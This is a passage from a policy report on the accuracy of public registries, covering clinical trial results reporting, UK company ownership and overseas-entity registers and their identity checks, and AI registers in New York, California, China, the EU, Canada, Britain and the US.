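Compliance was poor under the older European register too, at 49.5% in a 2018 study that DeVito and colleagues cite. Six national regulators later began prompting sponsors to publish results. TranspariMED called this "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*. Four other regulators seemed to be doing little or nothing. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the national regulators, also says that earlier measures increased posting on the old register.

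The problem returned with the new register, CTIS. Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a study in which fewer than half of the phase II to IV trials fully complied on time. Some sponsors had uploaded summaries with no participant numbers or no data on the primary outcome. Others had redacted the data or written that they were still analysing it. The study also counted a missing lay summary as a failure, so its figure is not directly comparable with the American ones.

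Without review, a sponsor can meet the deadline by submitting a document that contains no results. American reviewers check for missing results before they accept a submission. DeVito and Goldacre found that 99.1% of trials with fully posted results also accounted for the required plans, probably because reviewers could send incomplete submissions back. This review costs the United States up to $14.5 million a year, according to TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*. It makes submitted entries more complete but has no effect on sponsors who submit nothing.

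After 20 health groups complained in June 2026, EMA began to email sponsors when their results fall due and to show national regulators which trials are late. It has also promised to publish the number of trials with results by the end of the year, but has not agreed to name late sponsors or have someone check the summaries.

### Why large sponsors do better

Large sponsors report on time far more often than small ones. In DeVito and Goldacre's data, the gap depends heavily on the task:

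| Trials the sponsor has on the registry | Registered on time | Checked the entry in the past year | Reported results on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 86.1% | 61.6% | 19.4% |
| 12 to 220 | 85.8% | 67.1% | 29.7% |
| 221 to 987 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| 988 to 3,341 | 93.1% | 91.7% | 66.5% |

The first column of percentages makes all sponsors look better than they are, because it excludes trials that were never registered. Even so, the smallest sponsors are only 7 percentage points behind the largest at registering on time, but 47 points behind at reporting. All three duties come from the same law and carry the same threat of fines, so differences in the penalty can't explain why the gap is so much larger for reporting.

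Workload is part of the answer. Reporting results takes far more work than registering, and a sponsor with a thousand trials can employ specialists who do it every week, while a small research team may do it once and have to learn the system first. Workload explains the middle column less well. Confirming that an entry is still correct takes little work, yet the smallest sponsors had not done it for 38% of their trials. They may have forgotten, because few people outside the registry ask whether a sponsor has checked its entry this year, whereas editors do ask about registration.

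The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed concealment in the April 2026 announcement, saying that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, both lawyers, disagree, saying that in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility or a sponsor that no longer exists. Baluguri and Anderson (2026), in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*, likewise describe manual data entry as laborious and error-prone, and list turnover and a lack of expertise among the causes of delay. They tested a language model that drafts registration entries from a trial's plan, which could reduce the work, but they did not test it on results.

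Most of the evidence favours the lawyers. Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to hide a failed trial, but they report on time more often than universities do. Duchesnay had already entered its results when it stopped. If most sponsors had been hiding something valuable, a letter that was unlikely to lead to a fine would probably not have changed their minds in three weeks.

Carelessness and calculation also overlap. An organisation that expected a large fine for missing a deadline would assign someone to track it, but one that expects to lose $21 has little reason to. Fines could therefore reduce honest failures too, although reminders would do so more cheaply, and neither would help where the sponsor has disappeared.

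One finding does fit deliberate concealment. DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. Companies seem to report most of their trials close to the deadline and the rest late or never. Some sponsors of those remaining trials will have gone out of business, but others may be hiding bad results, and a reminder is unlikely to persuade them to report.

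## Checking what registrants submit about ownership

Reminders and fines can get missing entries filed, but a registry has to find false entries before it can correct them. Company ownership is especially hard to check. A person who hides behind a company has a strong reason to file the wrong name, and the few people who know the right one may be paid by that person. The UK has two public ownership registers, both run by Companies House, the government's registrar of companies. One lists the people who control UK companies, and the other lists those who control foreign companies that own UK land.

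### A register that accepted almost anything

Since 2016, UK companies have had to name their "people with significant control". This means anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or controls the company in some other way. A company with no such person can file a statement saying so. For years, Companies House published these filings with hardly any checks.

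With a team of volunteer data scientists, the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register as it stood on 1 March 2018. It found that 87% of companies had named at least one controller. Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5%, but that figure mainly counted companies that had filed nothing. The filings themselves looked much worse:

- 335,010 companies stated that they had no controller. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 registered companies did so.
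- 10,150 companies named a foreign company that probably did not qualify, because it was not in a country with an eligible stock exchange.
- 328 companies belonged to circular structures, in which they appeared to control themselves.
- A few controllers had impossible birth dates, including one who had not been born yet.

These counts are not an error rate, because many companies really have no controller. But Companies House accepted this statement without evidence, so it could not tell which filings were true. One new company filed it even though Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, and his wife each held more than 25%. Two newspapers reported the omission, which Hunt's spokesman blamed on a mistake by his accountant.

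Companies House dealt with the birth date errors by adding age prompts and restricted menus to its form for new companies. The other problems remained in 2019, when a repeat analysis, Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*, found 336,224 companies with no declared controller and 487 in circular structures, though the number naming a foreign company had fallen to 8,872. Outsiders could find the errors because the data was public, but nobody was making the companies correct them.

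Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) used a broader definition and counted about 50,000 UK companies that named a foreign company as their controller. Tax Policy Associates considers the vast majority of these entries unlawful, though its automated method also flagged some lawful ones. Many filers probably didn't know the rule, and the online form didn't warn them. Prosecutions for breaking the ownership rules fell from 43 in 2016 to none in 2022.

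### Compulsory identity checks

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House powers to question, reject and remove information, and introduced identity checks, which became compulsory on 18 November 2025. Directors and controllers can prove their identity online, at a Post Office or through an authorised agent, such as an accountant. They receive a personal code and link it to each of their roles. Nobody can form a company until its directors have done this. Existing directors had to supply their codes with the company's next annual confirmation statement, which was due by 17 November 2026.

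Many directors and controllers left identity verification late. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) states that only 55% of directors and 42% of controllers had reported a verified identity by the end of June 2026. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statements and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. The June figures count people and the November ones count companies, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

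Companies House relied heavily on letters, sending 983,000 about missing identity checks between November 2025 and May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). The Insolvency Service, which prosecutes company offences, won its first convictions in September. The three directors were fined £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, according to its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One of them had verified her identity about nine months late, shortly before the hearing.

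Companies House also began to stop suspicious filings before they reached the register. It blocked 26,797 in 2025-26, up from 10,588 the year before, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). These included 9,556 applications to form companies, or about one for every 85 companies formed. The increase could reflect better detection, more attempted fraud or both, and the count doesn't measure how many false filings got through.

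The removals were larger. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) gives these totals up to March 2026:

| Information removed | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies' registered office addresses | 151,000 |
| Addresses of directors and other officers | 119,000 |
| Addresses of controllers | 95,200 |
| Company formation documents with personal details redacted | 77,900 |
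| Other documents | 22,900 |

The annual report presents these figures as one year's work, but most of them probably cover two. The government's announcement *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register* counts the 151,000 office addresses from March 2024. A Companies House official quoted by Spotlight on Corruption gave slightly lower running totals for officers' addresses and formation documents, counted from the same date.

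### What an identity check can prove

Tax Policy Associates imagines an oligarch who owns a UK company through a Panamanian company whose shares are in his personal chef's name. The UK company should name the oligarch as its controller. If it names the chef instead, the chef can pass the identity check with a genuine passport, because the check establishes that the chef is a real person but not that the chef controls the company. Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) criticised the plans for this reason in *Catch me if you can*, before Parliament passed the Act.

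Criminals have already exploited the fact that a real person named as a company's owner may not actually own it. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that fraudsters had set up companies using personal details that people in a Northern Ireland community had been paid to share. It responded by flagging every application from the area for extra checks.

Identity checks are still worth having. They make it much harder to appoint a director under an invented name, as someone once did with "Darth Vader", and they give investigators a real person to question. If the codes work as intended, they should also help Companies House connect all the companies that one person controls, which was difficult when a man could register under six spellings of his name.

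The checks also seem to have made the register more current. In the two weeks after they became compulsory, Companies House accepted 96% more changes to controllers' details than in the same period of 2024. By November 2026 people had made more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Many people who had to return to the register for the checks evidently corrected other details as well.

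### Foreign companies that own UK land

The Register of Overseas Entities sets a much stronger condition for filing, because a regulated UK professional must verify the information in the entry. Parliament created the register quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and ministers promised that it would identify anonymous foreign owners. A foreign company that has bought land in England or Wales since 1999 must register its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. If it doesn't, it cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against the land.

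The condition brought in most of the companies. The register held 19,790 of them the day after the January 2023 deadline and 28,897 six months later. To estimate how many were missing, Advani and colleagues compared the register with HM Land Registry's list of foreign owners and found 5,500 owners with no match. About 300 of these had bought before 1999 and were exempt, up to 800 might have sold their land already, and between 400 and 1,100 were probably registered under a slightly different name. That left at least 3,400 owners that had broken the law. The plausible range for the share of all foreign owners that had failed to register was 12% to 17%, so 83% to 88% had registered.

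By March 2026 the number had reached 33,140, according to Companies House, which doesn't give a registration rate. Fines may have helped. Companies House had issued 445 penalties for failing to register, totalling £23 million, although it later cancelled or wrote off 144 of them.

Yet the public still could not identify the owners of most of the land. Advani and colleagues counted a property as adequately covered only if the public could identify at least one person who benefited from it and could rule out any hidden ones. In August 2023, 109,000 of the 152,000 properties held by foreign companies (71%) failed this test. The main reasons overlap, so some properties appear in more than one row:

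| Reason | Properties affected |
|---|---|
| A trust is involved | 69,000 |
| The foreign company has no matching entry | 15,000 |
| The entry names no beneficial owner | 11,000 |
| The entry names another company, with no apparent legal basis | 8,000 |
| The entry names only people with control, not anyone who benefits | 7,300 |
| A partnership is involved | 2,400 |

Even if every missing company had registered and given perfect information, at least 94,000 properties, or 62% of the total, would still have failed. Most of the failures therefore involved companies that had registered.

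Trusts were the largest problem. In a trust, one person (the trustee) manages property for the benefit of others. If a trustee owned the foreign company, Companies House usually collected the beneficiaries' names but did not publish them. If the foreign company was itself the trustee, it did not have to mention the trust. The register then showed the company's own shareholders, who typically had no stake in the property. Advani and colleagues argue that this is worse than a blank entry, because a reader would think they had found the owner. They put the number of such properties at 18,000 or more, including about 3,000 held by nominees, which are trustees that simply hold the property and follow the beneficiary's instructions.

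Exemptions hid other owners. A foreign company owned by five people with 20% each could hold a block of London flats without naming any of its owners on the register, because each was below the 25% threshold. A company could also state that it had no reason to believe it had any registrable owners, and the professional who verified its entry did not have to check that statement. Some entries led only to another company. About 3,700 foreign companies named a registered foreign company as an owner, and in 77% of these cases the second company's entry didn't provide valid information about its owners either.

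The government disputed this measure, arguing that the register was meant to identify the owners of the foreign companies, who may not be the people who benefit from the land. It also argued that trust information should go only to public authorities. Even by that standard, Advani and colleagues found that essential information was missing for 31% of the properties. The 31% figure is the better measure for the police, while the 71% figure is more relevant to a journalist or a tenant.

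The rules have changed since 2023. The Bill that became the 2023 Act contained a clause extending registration to trustees that had escaped it because nobody regulated them. Since August 2025, members of the public have been able to apply to see trust information. By March 2026, Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight.

In the earlier model, the right to sell the land is a very large B, which explains why most companies filed. But q, the chance of losing that right over a false entry, is low, because a buyer only needs the seller to be on the register. Many companies answered the form truthfully, but it had no question about who benefited from the land, and checking their answers cannot fix that omission.

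### Five kinds of check

A check compares an entry with something else, and what it can find depends on what that is:

| Compared with | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The required format | Blanks, impossible dates, invalid numbers | Plausible false answers | Almost nothing per entry once built |
| Another database | Missing registrants, dissolved companies, banned directors | Facts that neither database holds | Low if both use the same identifiers |
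| A document | Invented people, misspelt names, wrong birth dates | Forgeries, and real people who front for others | Time for every registrant, plus staff or agents |
| A physical inspection | Companies that are not at their address | Who owns or controls the company | High, because someone has to visit |
| A person with an opposed interest | False claims that hurt that person | Anything that all the insiders want hidden | Low for the registry, higher for the person who objects |

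Companies House could have used format checks much earlier. When foreign landowners named a UK company as their owner, 19% of the company numbers they gave were invalid, and a computer could have rejected these immediately. For the 50,000 companies with foreign controllers, Tax Policy Associates suggests a similar fix, in which filers must acknowledge a warning before they continue. This would help people who had misunderstood the rule, but a dishonest filer would learn only to enter a person's name, and could name someone who isn't the real owner.

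Comparing a registry with other databases can reveal who is missing from it, which checking its existing entries cannot do. The comparison works badly without a shared identifier. Advani and colleagues had to match companies by name, and when they checked 100 apparently unregistered landowners by hand, 13 were registered. A government that fined everyone on the unmatched list would have penalised many companies that had registered. The Bill required foreign companies to report the title numbers of their land, which would let officials match the two registers directly.

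Land registrations, reviews of trial results and identity checks all rely mainly on documents, which can be forged. Companies House describes five companies that filed false accounts, claiming turnover of up to £642 million, and named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge. The accounts might have looked convincing, but a call to one of the named accountants would have shown that they were false.

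Reliability also depends on who examines the document. Authorised agents had verified 783,000 of their own clients by March 2026. According to ACCA's *Companies House identity verification*, agents are legally accountable for their checks and can lose their authorised status if those checks are inadequate. By March, Companies House listed 56 agents whose authorisation had ended and 74 who were suspended.

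Physical inspection is useful when an entry describes something an inspector can see. The Insolvency Service investigated three linked firms that had helped to register more than 11,000 companies, and found many of them at a single address where the post was piling up. But an inspector can't see who owns a company by visiting its office. Similarly, an inspector at a data centre could see the chips but not how much computing was used to train a model. Investigations are also too slow to use on every entry. Companies House referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service in 2025-26, when the register held 5.48 million companies.

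One reason land titles are so reliable is that a person with an opposing interest often knows more than any official. Some company entries also affect people who would challenge them. For example, a householder who receives a stranger's debt letters because a company has used their address has good reason to complain. But a hidden owner and the person paid to act as a front both want the owner to stay hidden, and the person they are deceiving may not know that the company exists.

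The law instead requires accountants and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties to tell Companies House when the register does not match what they know about a client. HSF Kramer's *Changes to discrepancy reporting requirements* (2023) explains that they now have to report only material differences, such as a wrong name that may reasonably be linked to money laundering or to hiding details of the client's business. These firms also depend on the client for their fees. ICAEW supervises accountancy firms, and its *Reporting discrepancies in the PSC register* notes that some had failed to report material differences.

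Altering an entry afterwards can also undo all of these checks. In March 2026 Companies House apologised for a security flaw that could have let users of its filing service change other companies' details, according to ICAS's *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue* (2026).

### Delay, cost and exclusion

Businesses often object that checks slow down honest registrants and shut some of them out. The first year of identity checks provides some support for this. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* reports that on-time filing of confirmation statements dropped to 55%. The average wait on Companies House's phone line rose from 1 minute 24 seconds to 3 minutes 55 seconds, and customer satisfaction fell from just over 80% to 75%. Part of the trouble was that registrants had more to do after proving their identity. Harrison Drury's *Six months into Companies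 House identity verification process* (2026) explains that a person verifies once but must submit the code separately for every company.

Most people seem to have found the check itself easy. In a February 2026 survey, 90% of those who had completed it said so, though the survey left out anyone who had given up. Hillier Hopkins' *Has Companies House ID verification worked?* describes difficulties for people who are elderly or have no email address or current photo ID, and says the alternative routes added later are not always straightforward. Companies House describes a customer on a remote Scottish island whose health conditions made travel difficult and facial recognition unreliable. The customer passed only after an adviser had guided them through each step. This kind of help can keep people from being excluded, but it costs far more than an automated check.

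There is little sign that the checks stopped people from starting companies. The number of new companies rose from 801,871 in 2024-25 to 815,280 in 2025-26, although the checks were compulsory for less than five months of that year. Applications to close a company rose by 24% after the checks began. Some owners may have found the process too much trouble, while others may have been closing dormant companies or avoiding scrutiny.

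Ownership rules are meant to keep some registrants out. Money launderers had made heavy use of Scottish limited partnerships, a type of business that did not have to name its controllers until June 2017. Global Witness found that by the end of that year, new registrations were 80% below their 2015 peak. Companies House was not yet verifying the names, so having to give one may have been enough to deter some people. Others may have moved to another kind of company or another country.

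If seven million people each spend half an hour on the identity check and value their time at £20 an hour, the total cost to them is roughly £70 million, most of it paid once. Companies House cites an estimate that a fully verified register would be worth an extra £210 million to £400 million a year. That is a forecast, but the checks would be good value even if it were several times too high.

Phasing in the checks reduces disruption but leaves gaps in the meantime. People who file on behalf of companies will not have to verify their identity before the end of 2027, according to PKF Francis Clark (2026). Spotlight on Corruption says the government has set no date for extending the checks to limited partnerships or to companies that act as directors of other companies.

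Expensive checks don't have to cover everyone. Advani and colleagues recommend that Companies House copy the tax authority, which investigates the riskiest cases and a separate random sample. The random sample would also produce the error rate that is missing from all the official figures. With 400 foreign companies chosen at random, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049

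or about five percentage points either way. The investigators would still have to find out who really owned each of the 400 companies, but that is a more manageable task than doing it for all 33,140.

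## AI registers now in operation

AI registers are much newer than the registries described so far, and they do not all list the same kind of thing. New York will list companies. China lists services offered to the public. Under European law, developers report individual models, and the British, Canadian and US governments list software that their own officials use. Because the entries differ in kind, the longest register is not necessarily the most complete.

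### New York's list of developers

A company has to file in New York only if it has trained a frontier model, or started to, and its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. Companies that only use, host or build on another company's model do not count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money and has little revenue does not have to file either. It would still have to report serious safety incidents to the same state office, so the office may oversee developers that are not on its list.

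Companies that meet both tests must file a statement before they can legally build or offer a frontier model in New York. This applies even if only part of the activity takes place in the state, according to the disclosure section published by the New York State Senate. A company that trains its models in Texas still needs a statement if it deploys them in New York. Companies must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

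The statement describes the company, not its models, so a developer with one frontier model files the same form as a developer with ten. A privately held developer names everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the developer names only those who own at least half, so a listed company with widely spread shares may have nobody to name. New York could probably start recording models without passing another law. The statement has to contain whatever information the office requires, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the office may also consider new reporting and publication duties.

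The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (EconoTimes), 52 days before the January 1 deadline. The disclosure section does not require officials to verify what companies file, and the office has few people to do it. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's new AI enforcement unit was still recruiting in mid-November. A state research centre will also check AI companies' work (Shanklin, 2026, *New York will independently test AI models*). Its tests might show that a model is more dangerous than its developer reported, but they would not show who owns the developer.

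Vivek Mohan of the law firm Gibson Dunn, interviewed for Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, nevertheless predicted that the department would vigorously enforce clear-cut duties, such as filing the statement and paying the fee. He was less sure about vaguer duties, such as deciding which incidents to report. His prediction is plausible because a missing statement is easy to prove.

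The office must hold a hearing before it can charge the penalty of $1,000 a day, and it can add any unpaid share of the costs. In court, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* counts failure to file the disclosure statement among these violations. Even with both penalties, a company that stayed off the list for a year could owe less than 0.3% of its revenue for a first violation. The Act gives customers and competitors no right to sue.

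False entries may be a bigger problem than missing ones, because the section does not provide for cancelling an untrue statement. Suppose a private developer leaves out an investor who owns 6%. If nobody notices until the statement comes up for renewal two years later, the daily penalties could total $730,000, and the attorney general might argue that the statement was not compliant. But the developer would have had a statement on file the whole time, and it is far from clear that the ban on operating would ever have applied. In the earlier model, B is very large here, but q may be close to zero.

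The fee might slightly improve coverage. The department divides the costs among the large developers, so each company pays less when the office knows about more of them. If the costs were $6 million a year and split equally, five developers would pay $1.2 million each and six would pay $1 million. Registered companies therefore have a reason to report a missing competitor. The saving is trivial for companies of this size, but reporting a competitor takes very little effort.

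The public will see the list of companies that have filed, but not their contacts. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* (Public.Law), developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028, the governor and legislative leaders will receive a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

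A federal challenge could stop the scheme before it produces much evidence. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review state AI laws and challenge those they consider too burdensome. One lawyer told Cybersecurity Law Report that a challenge to the RAISE Act was "almost guaranteed".

### California has the reports but no register

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, uses the same size thresholds as New York's. It has been in effect since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. The main differences between California and New York are these:

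| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must file a disclosure statement | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Regulator can make new rules | Broad power | No broad power |
| The Act protects whistleblowers | No | Yes |

The last row may matter for accuracy because employees are among the few people who would know that a company had filed something false, and California's law gives them some protection for saying so.

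Both states also require developers to publish transparency reports on individual models, and the requirements are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must post on its own website the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outsiders were involved in them.

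Someone could build a fairly good list of released frontier models by collecting these reports. The list would have most of what a simple model register needs, but each company would maintain its own part. A researcher who found no report for a model would have to work out whether the developer had broken the law, put the report somewhere unexpected or trained the model with less than 10^26 FLOP. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted version for five years.

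Models used only inside the company are a larger gap. The reports are due on deployment, so a developer can train a powerful model, use it internally for months and publish nothing about it. In New York, the office would receive the confidential risk summaries, which may mention the model, but the Act does not require those summaries to list every model the developer has.

### China requires approval before launch

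China's register is the longest of these and has the strictest condition for entry. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares it with Britain's, using the regulations, official guidance, application templates and published entries for both. The Chinese system is called Beian, an old administrative term for putting something on record, but for a company with a new chatbot it works more like a licence. A provider without an entry may be unable to launch its service. If it launches without one, the authorities can order the service offline, fine the company and, in extreme cases, prosecute the people responsible.

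The first binding rules, in 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. Later rules added synthetic images, video and voices, and then generative AI. The regulations apply the duty to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", but do not define these terms. In practice, the duty covers all AI services open to the Chinese public, including those developed abroad. A company that trains a model only for its own use seems not to be covered, a gap much like California's.

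Two procedures now run side by side. One of them, algorithm filing, covers a service and its effects on users. The provider submits its business licence, the identity papers of the person responsible for the algorithm, a security self-assessment, and product details such as the number of monthly users. The form depends on the type of algorithm, so providers of recommendation systems must address bias and manipulation, while providers of generative systems must address misinformation and national security.

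The separate registration for large models covers the underlying technology. The developer also submits its rules for labelling training data, its lists of blocked keywords and the tests it uses to evaluate the model. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then consult the developer and test the model over several rounds, although no law explicitly provides for this part of the process.

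Chinese officials therefore examine a product while its maker still needs their approval. British ethics committees have the same advantage over researchers who want to start a trial. However, Pi and colleagues doubt that the Chinese officials can fully check such detailed submissions. A tester can type blocked keywords into a chatbot and see how it responds, but would find it much harder to confirm where the training data came from.

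Some app stores also enforce the rule. They have removed apps that did not comply, and they ask for a registration number before listing new ones. Journals play a similar role in trial registration, but a researcher rejected by the *BMJ* can try hundreds of others. The app stores are following instructions from regulators, so a rejected developer should have fewer alternatives.

By November 2025 the published lists contained 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 companies and other organisations. About 87% of the algorithms were generative AI. Only 24% of the organisations had more than one entry, and the five with the most (Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing) had 105 between them, or less than 2% of the total. The register clearly reaches well beyond the big technology companies. But these counts cannot show what share of Chinese AI services is registered, because the study did not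 count the services that should be registered.

Companies may also have registered some algorithms more for subsidies than to comply with the law. Several local governments pay companies to register, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. This gives companies a reason to divide one product into several algorithms, or to register something they hardly use. A large share of organisations have only one entry, which suggests that splitting is uncommon. But this is weak evidence against subsidy-driven registration, since a company could also register one algorithm just for the subsidy.

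Outsiders see very little of what companies submit. The public entry gives the name and category of the algorithm, the company, the product, its main purpose and a registration number. The regulator releases the entries in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search the register must first download and combine the files.

The published entries can still be informative. DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before it launched the language model that made it widely known, so an outsider could have learned early on that the company was preparing a service. But DeepSeek had only two entries, which did not show how many models it had trained or which one a customer was using.

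Providers must report changes within ten working days and complete the cancellation procedure within twenty working days of closing a recommendation service. Both deadlines are far shorter than New York's two-year renewal period. Pi and colleagues did not set out to judge how well either country's register works, and they do not report how many providers update their entries on time.

### The European Union asks for models

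The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that makes developers notify an authority about each of their most capable models, whether or not they sell a particular service. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of New York's threshold. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the EU threshold in about 12 days. Developers, whatever their revenue, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, so the notice can be due before training ends.

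Notification gives the developer no permission and confirms that the model comes under stricter duties, including safety testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity, so C in the earlier model is much larger than the cost of notifying the Commission. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with New York's $1 million for a first violation.

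The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list matters for coverage as well as transparency, because it lets rivals and researchers check whether a developer has failed to notify the Commission of a model.

A second European register, the EU database, is meant to hold high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers will have to register a system before they put it on the market, and most entries will be public, except those on policing, migration and border control. But a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the first now take effect in December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well providers comply.

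### Governments that list their own software

Governments have also begun to register the AI that their own staff use. These registers should be easier to fill, because a government can order its own agencies to file. But governments are reluctant to fine their own agencies when they don't.

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 systems on it in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). They counted the answers in fields such as users, status and supplier, then examined what departments wrote in the descriptions about data, staff judgment, training and uncertainty. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the other three discussed and refined it. They did not measure how often they agreed on the coding, so the counts are more reliable than the findings about wording.

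| Feature | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Used inside government | 86% |
| Still in development | 44% |
| In regular use | 39% |
| Built by the government itself | 43.3% |
| Built by outside vendors | 38.1% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Does not specify its data | 24.4% |

Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear on the register. The register's coverage can't be calculated from these figures, because some of the missing bodies may not use AI and some of the 42 may have left systems out. The study covers only what departments wrote in the register, so it has no data on unlisted systems.

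About 100 systems have no description of their data practices, and others have only a phrase such as "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint". These phrases are about as vague as "investigational drug" was on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2005. A basic format check would have caught the missing descriptions, but someone has to read the entries to catch the vague ones.

Departments were more open about the limits of systems they were still trying out. Many of these entries use words such as "pilot" or "testing". Entries for established systems tend to stress speed and reliability, and many do not mention errors. One system uses computer vision to check identity documents, where poor images and new kinds of forgery cause mistakes, but its entry refers only to "certain criteria". Departments also rarely explained how they train staff to question a system's output.

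Das and colleagues argue that the pattern of these omissions makes AI look like a dependable tool instead of something that affects decisions people might want to contest. Part of the pattern probably has a simpler explanation. Many departments may just have answered the questions they were given, as many foreign landowners did on the British register that had no question about who benefits from the land. The fields that Das and colleagues list cover what a system does, who uses it, what data it needs and what results it brings, but not how often it is wrong or how staff learn to use it. Adding fields for error rates and staff training would help to show which explanation is right.

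The label "internal" can also mislead readers about whom a system affects. Officials at Canada's border agency operate a search tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, but the travellers have the most at stake. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, the most of any system on the register.

Britain's register is older and has stricter criteria. Since 2021 public bodies have been able to publish records of their algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In February 2024 the government made this compulsory for central departments and certain other public bodies when they use tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. The duty comes from government policy, not statute. No regulator reviews the records, and a department that doesn't publish one can still use its tool and faces no formal penalty.

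Even so, the rule had some effect. The number of tools departments had registered rose from fewer than ten in 2022 to roughly 80 by 2025, according to Pi and colleagues. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after registration became compulsory. AI use was also growing, so part of the increase would probably have happened under the voluntary scheme.

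Canada's register lists 409 systems and Britain's lists 80, but the two cover different things, so the counts can't establish which government has registered more of what it should. If Canada had listed only the 14% of its systems that are not mainly for internal use, it would have had about 57. Some of its internal systems, such as the border tool, would also meet the British test, and Britain has registered some systems it didn't have to, including a chatbot that answers its science department's staff about personnel matters.

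British records are much easier to use than Chinese ones. The public can read the full record, search by organisation or purpose, and sign up for alerts. Campaigners have used the records to investigate how the government uses algorithms. Outside scrutiny like this is the main check on accuracy, because a named senior official is responsible for each body's record and nobody independent confirms it. Outsiders can question an entry that looks wrong, but they will struggle to notice a tool that no department has mentioned.

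British entries may also go out of date without anyone breaking a rule. Bodies must update a record after a "substantive" change, such as training the tool on new data or moving it from a pilot into full use. They decide what counts as substantive and have no fixed deadline.

The United States has better evidence on accuracy, because auditors have compared federal agencies' lists of AI uses with what the lists were supposed to contain. An executive order of December 2020 required agencies to publish these lists. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only 5 of the 20 had provided complete information on every use, while the other 15 had left gaps or made errors. One faulty entry was enough to place an agency among the 15, so these figures do not show what share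 of entries were wrong. Still, a direct order from the president to agencies that worked for him was not enough to produce reliable lists.

### Registers that are too new to judge

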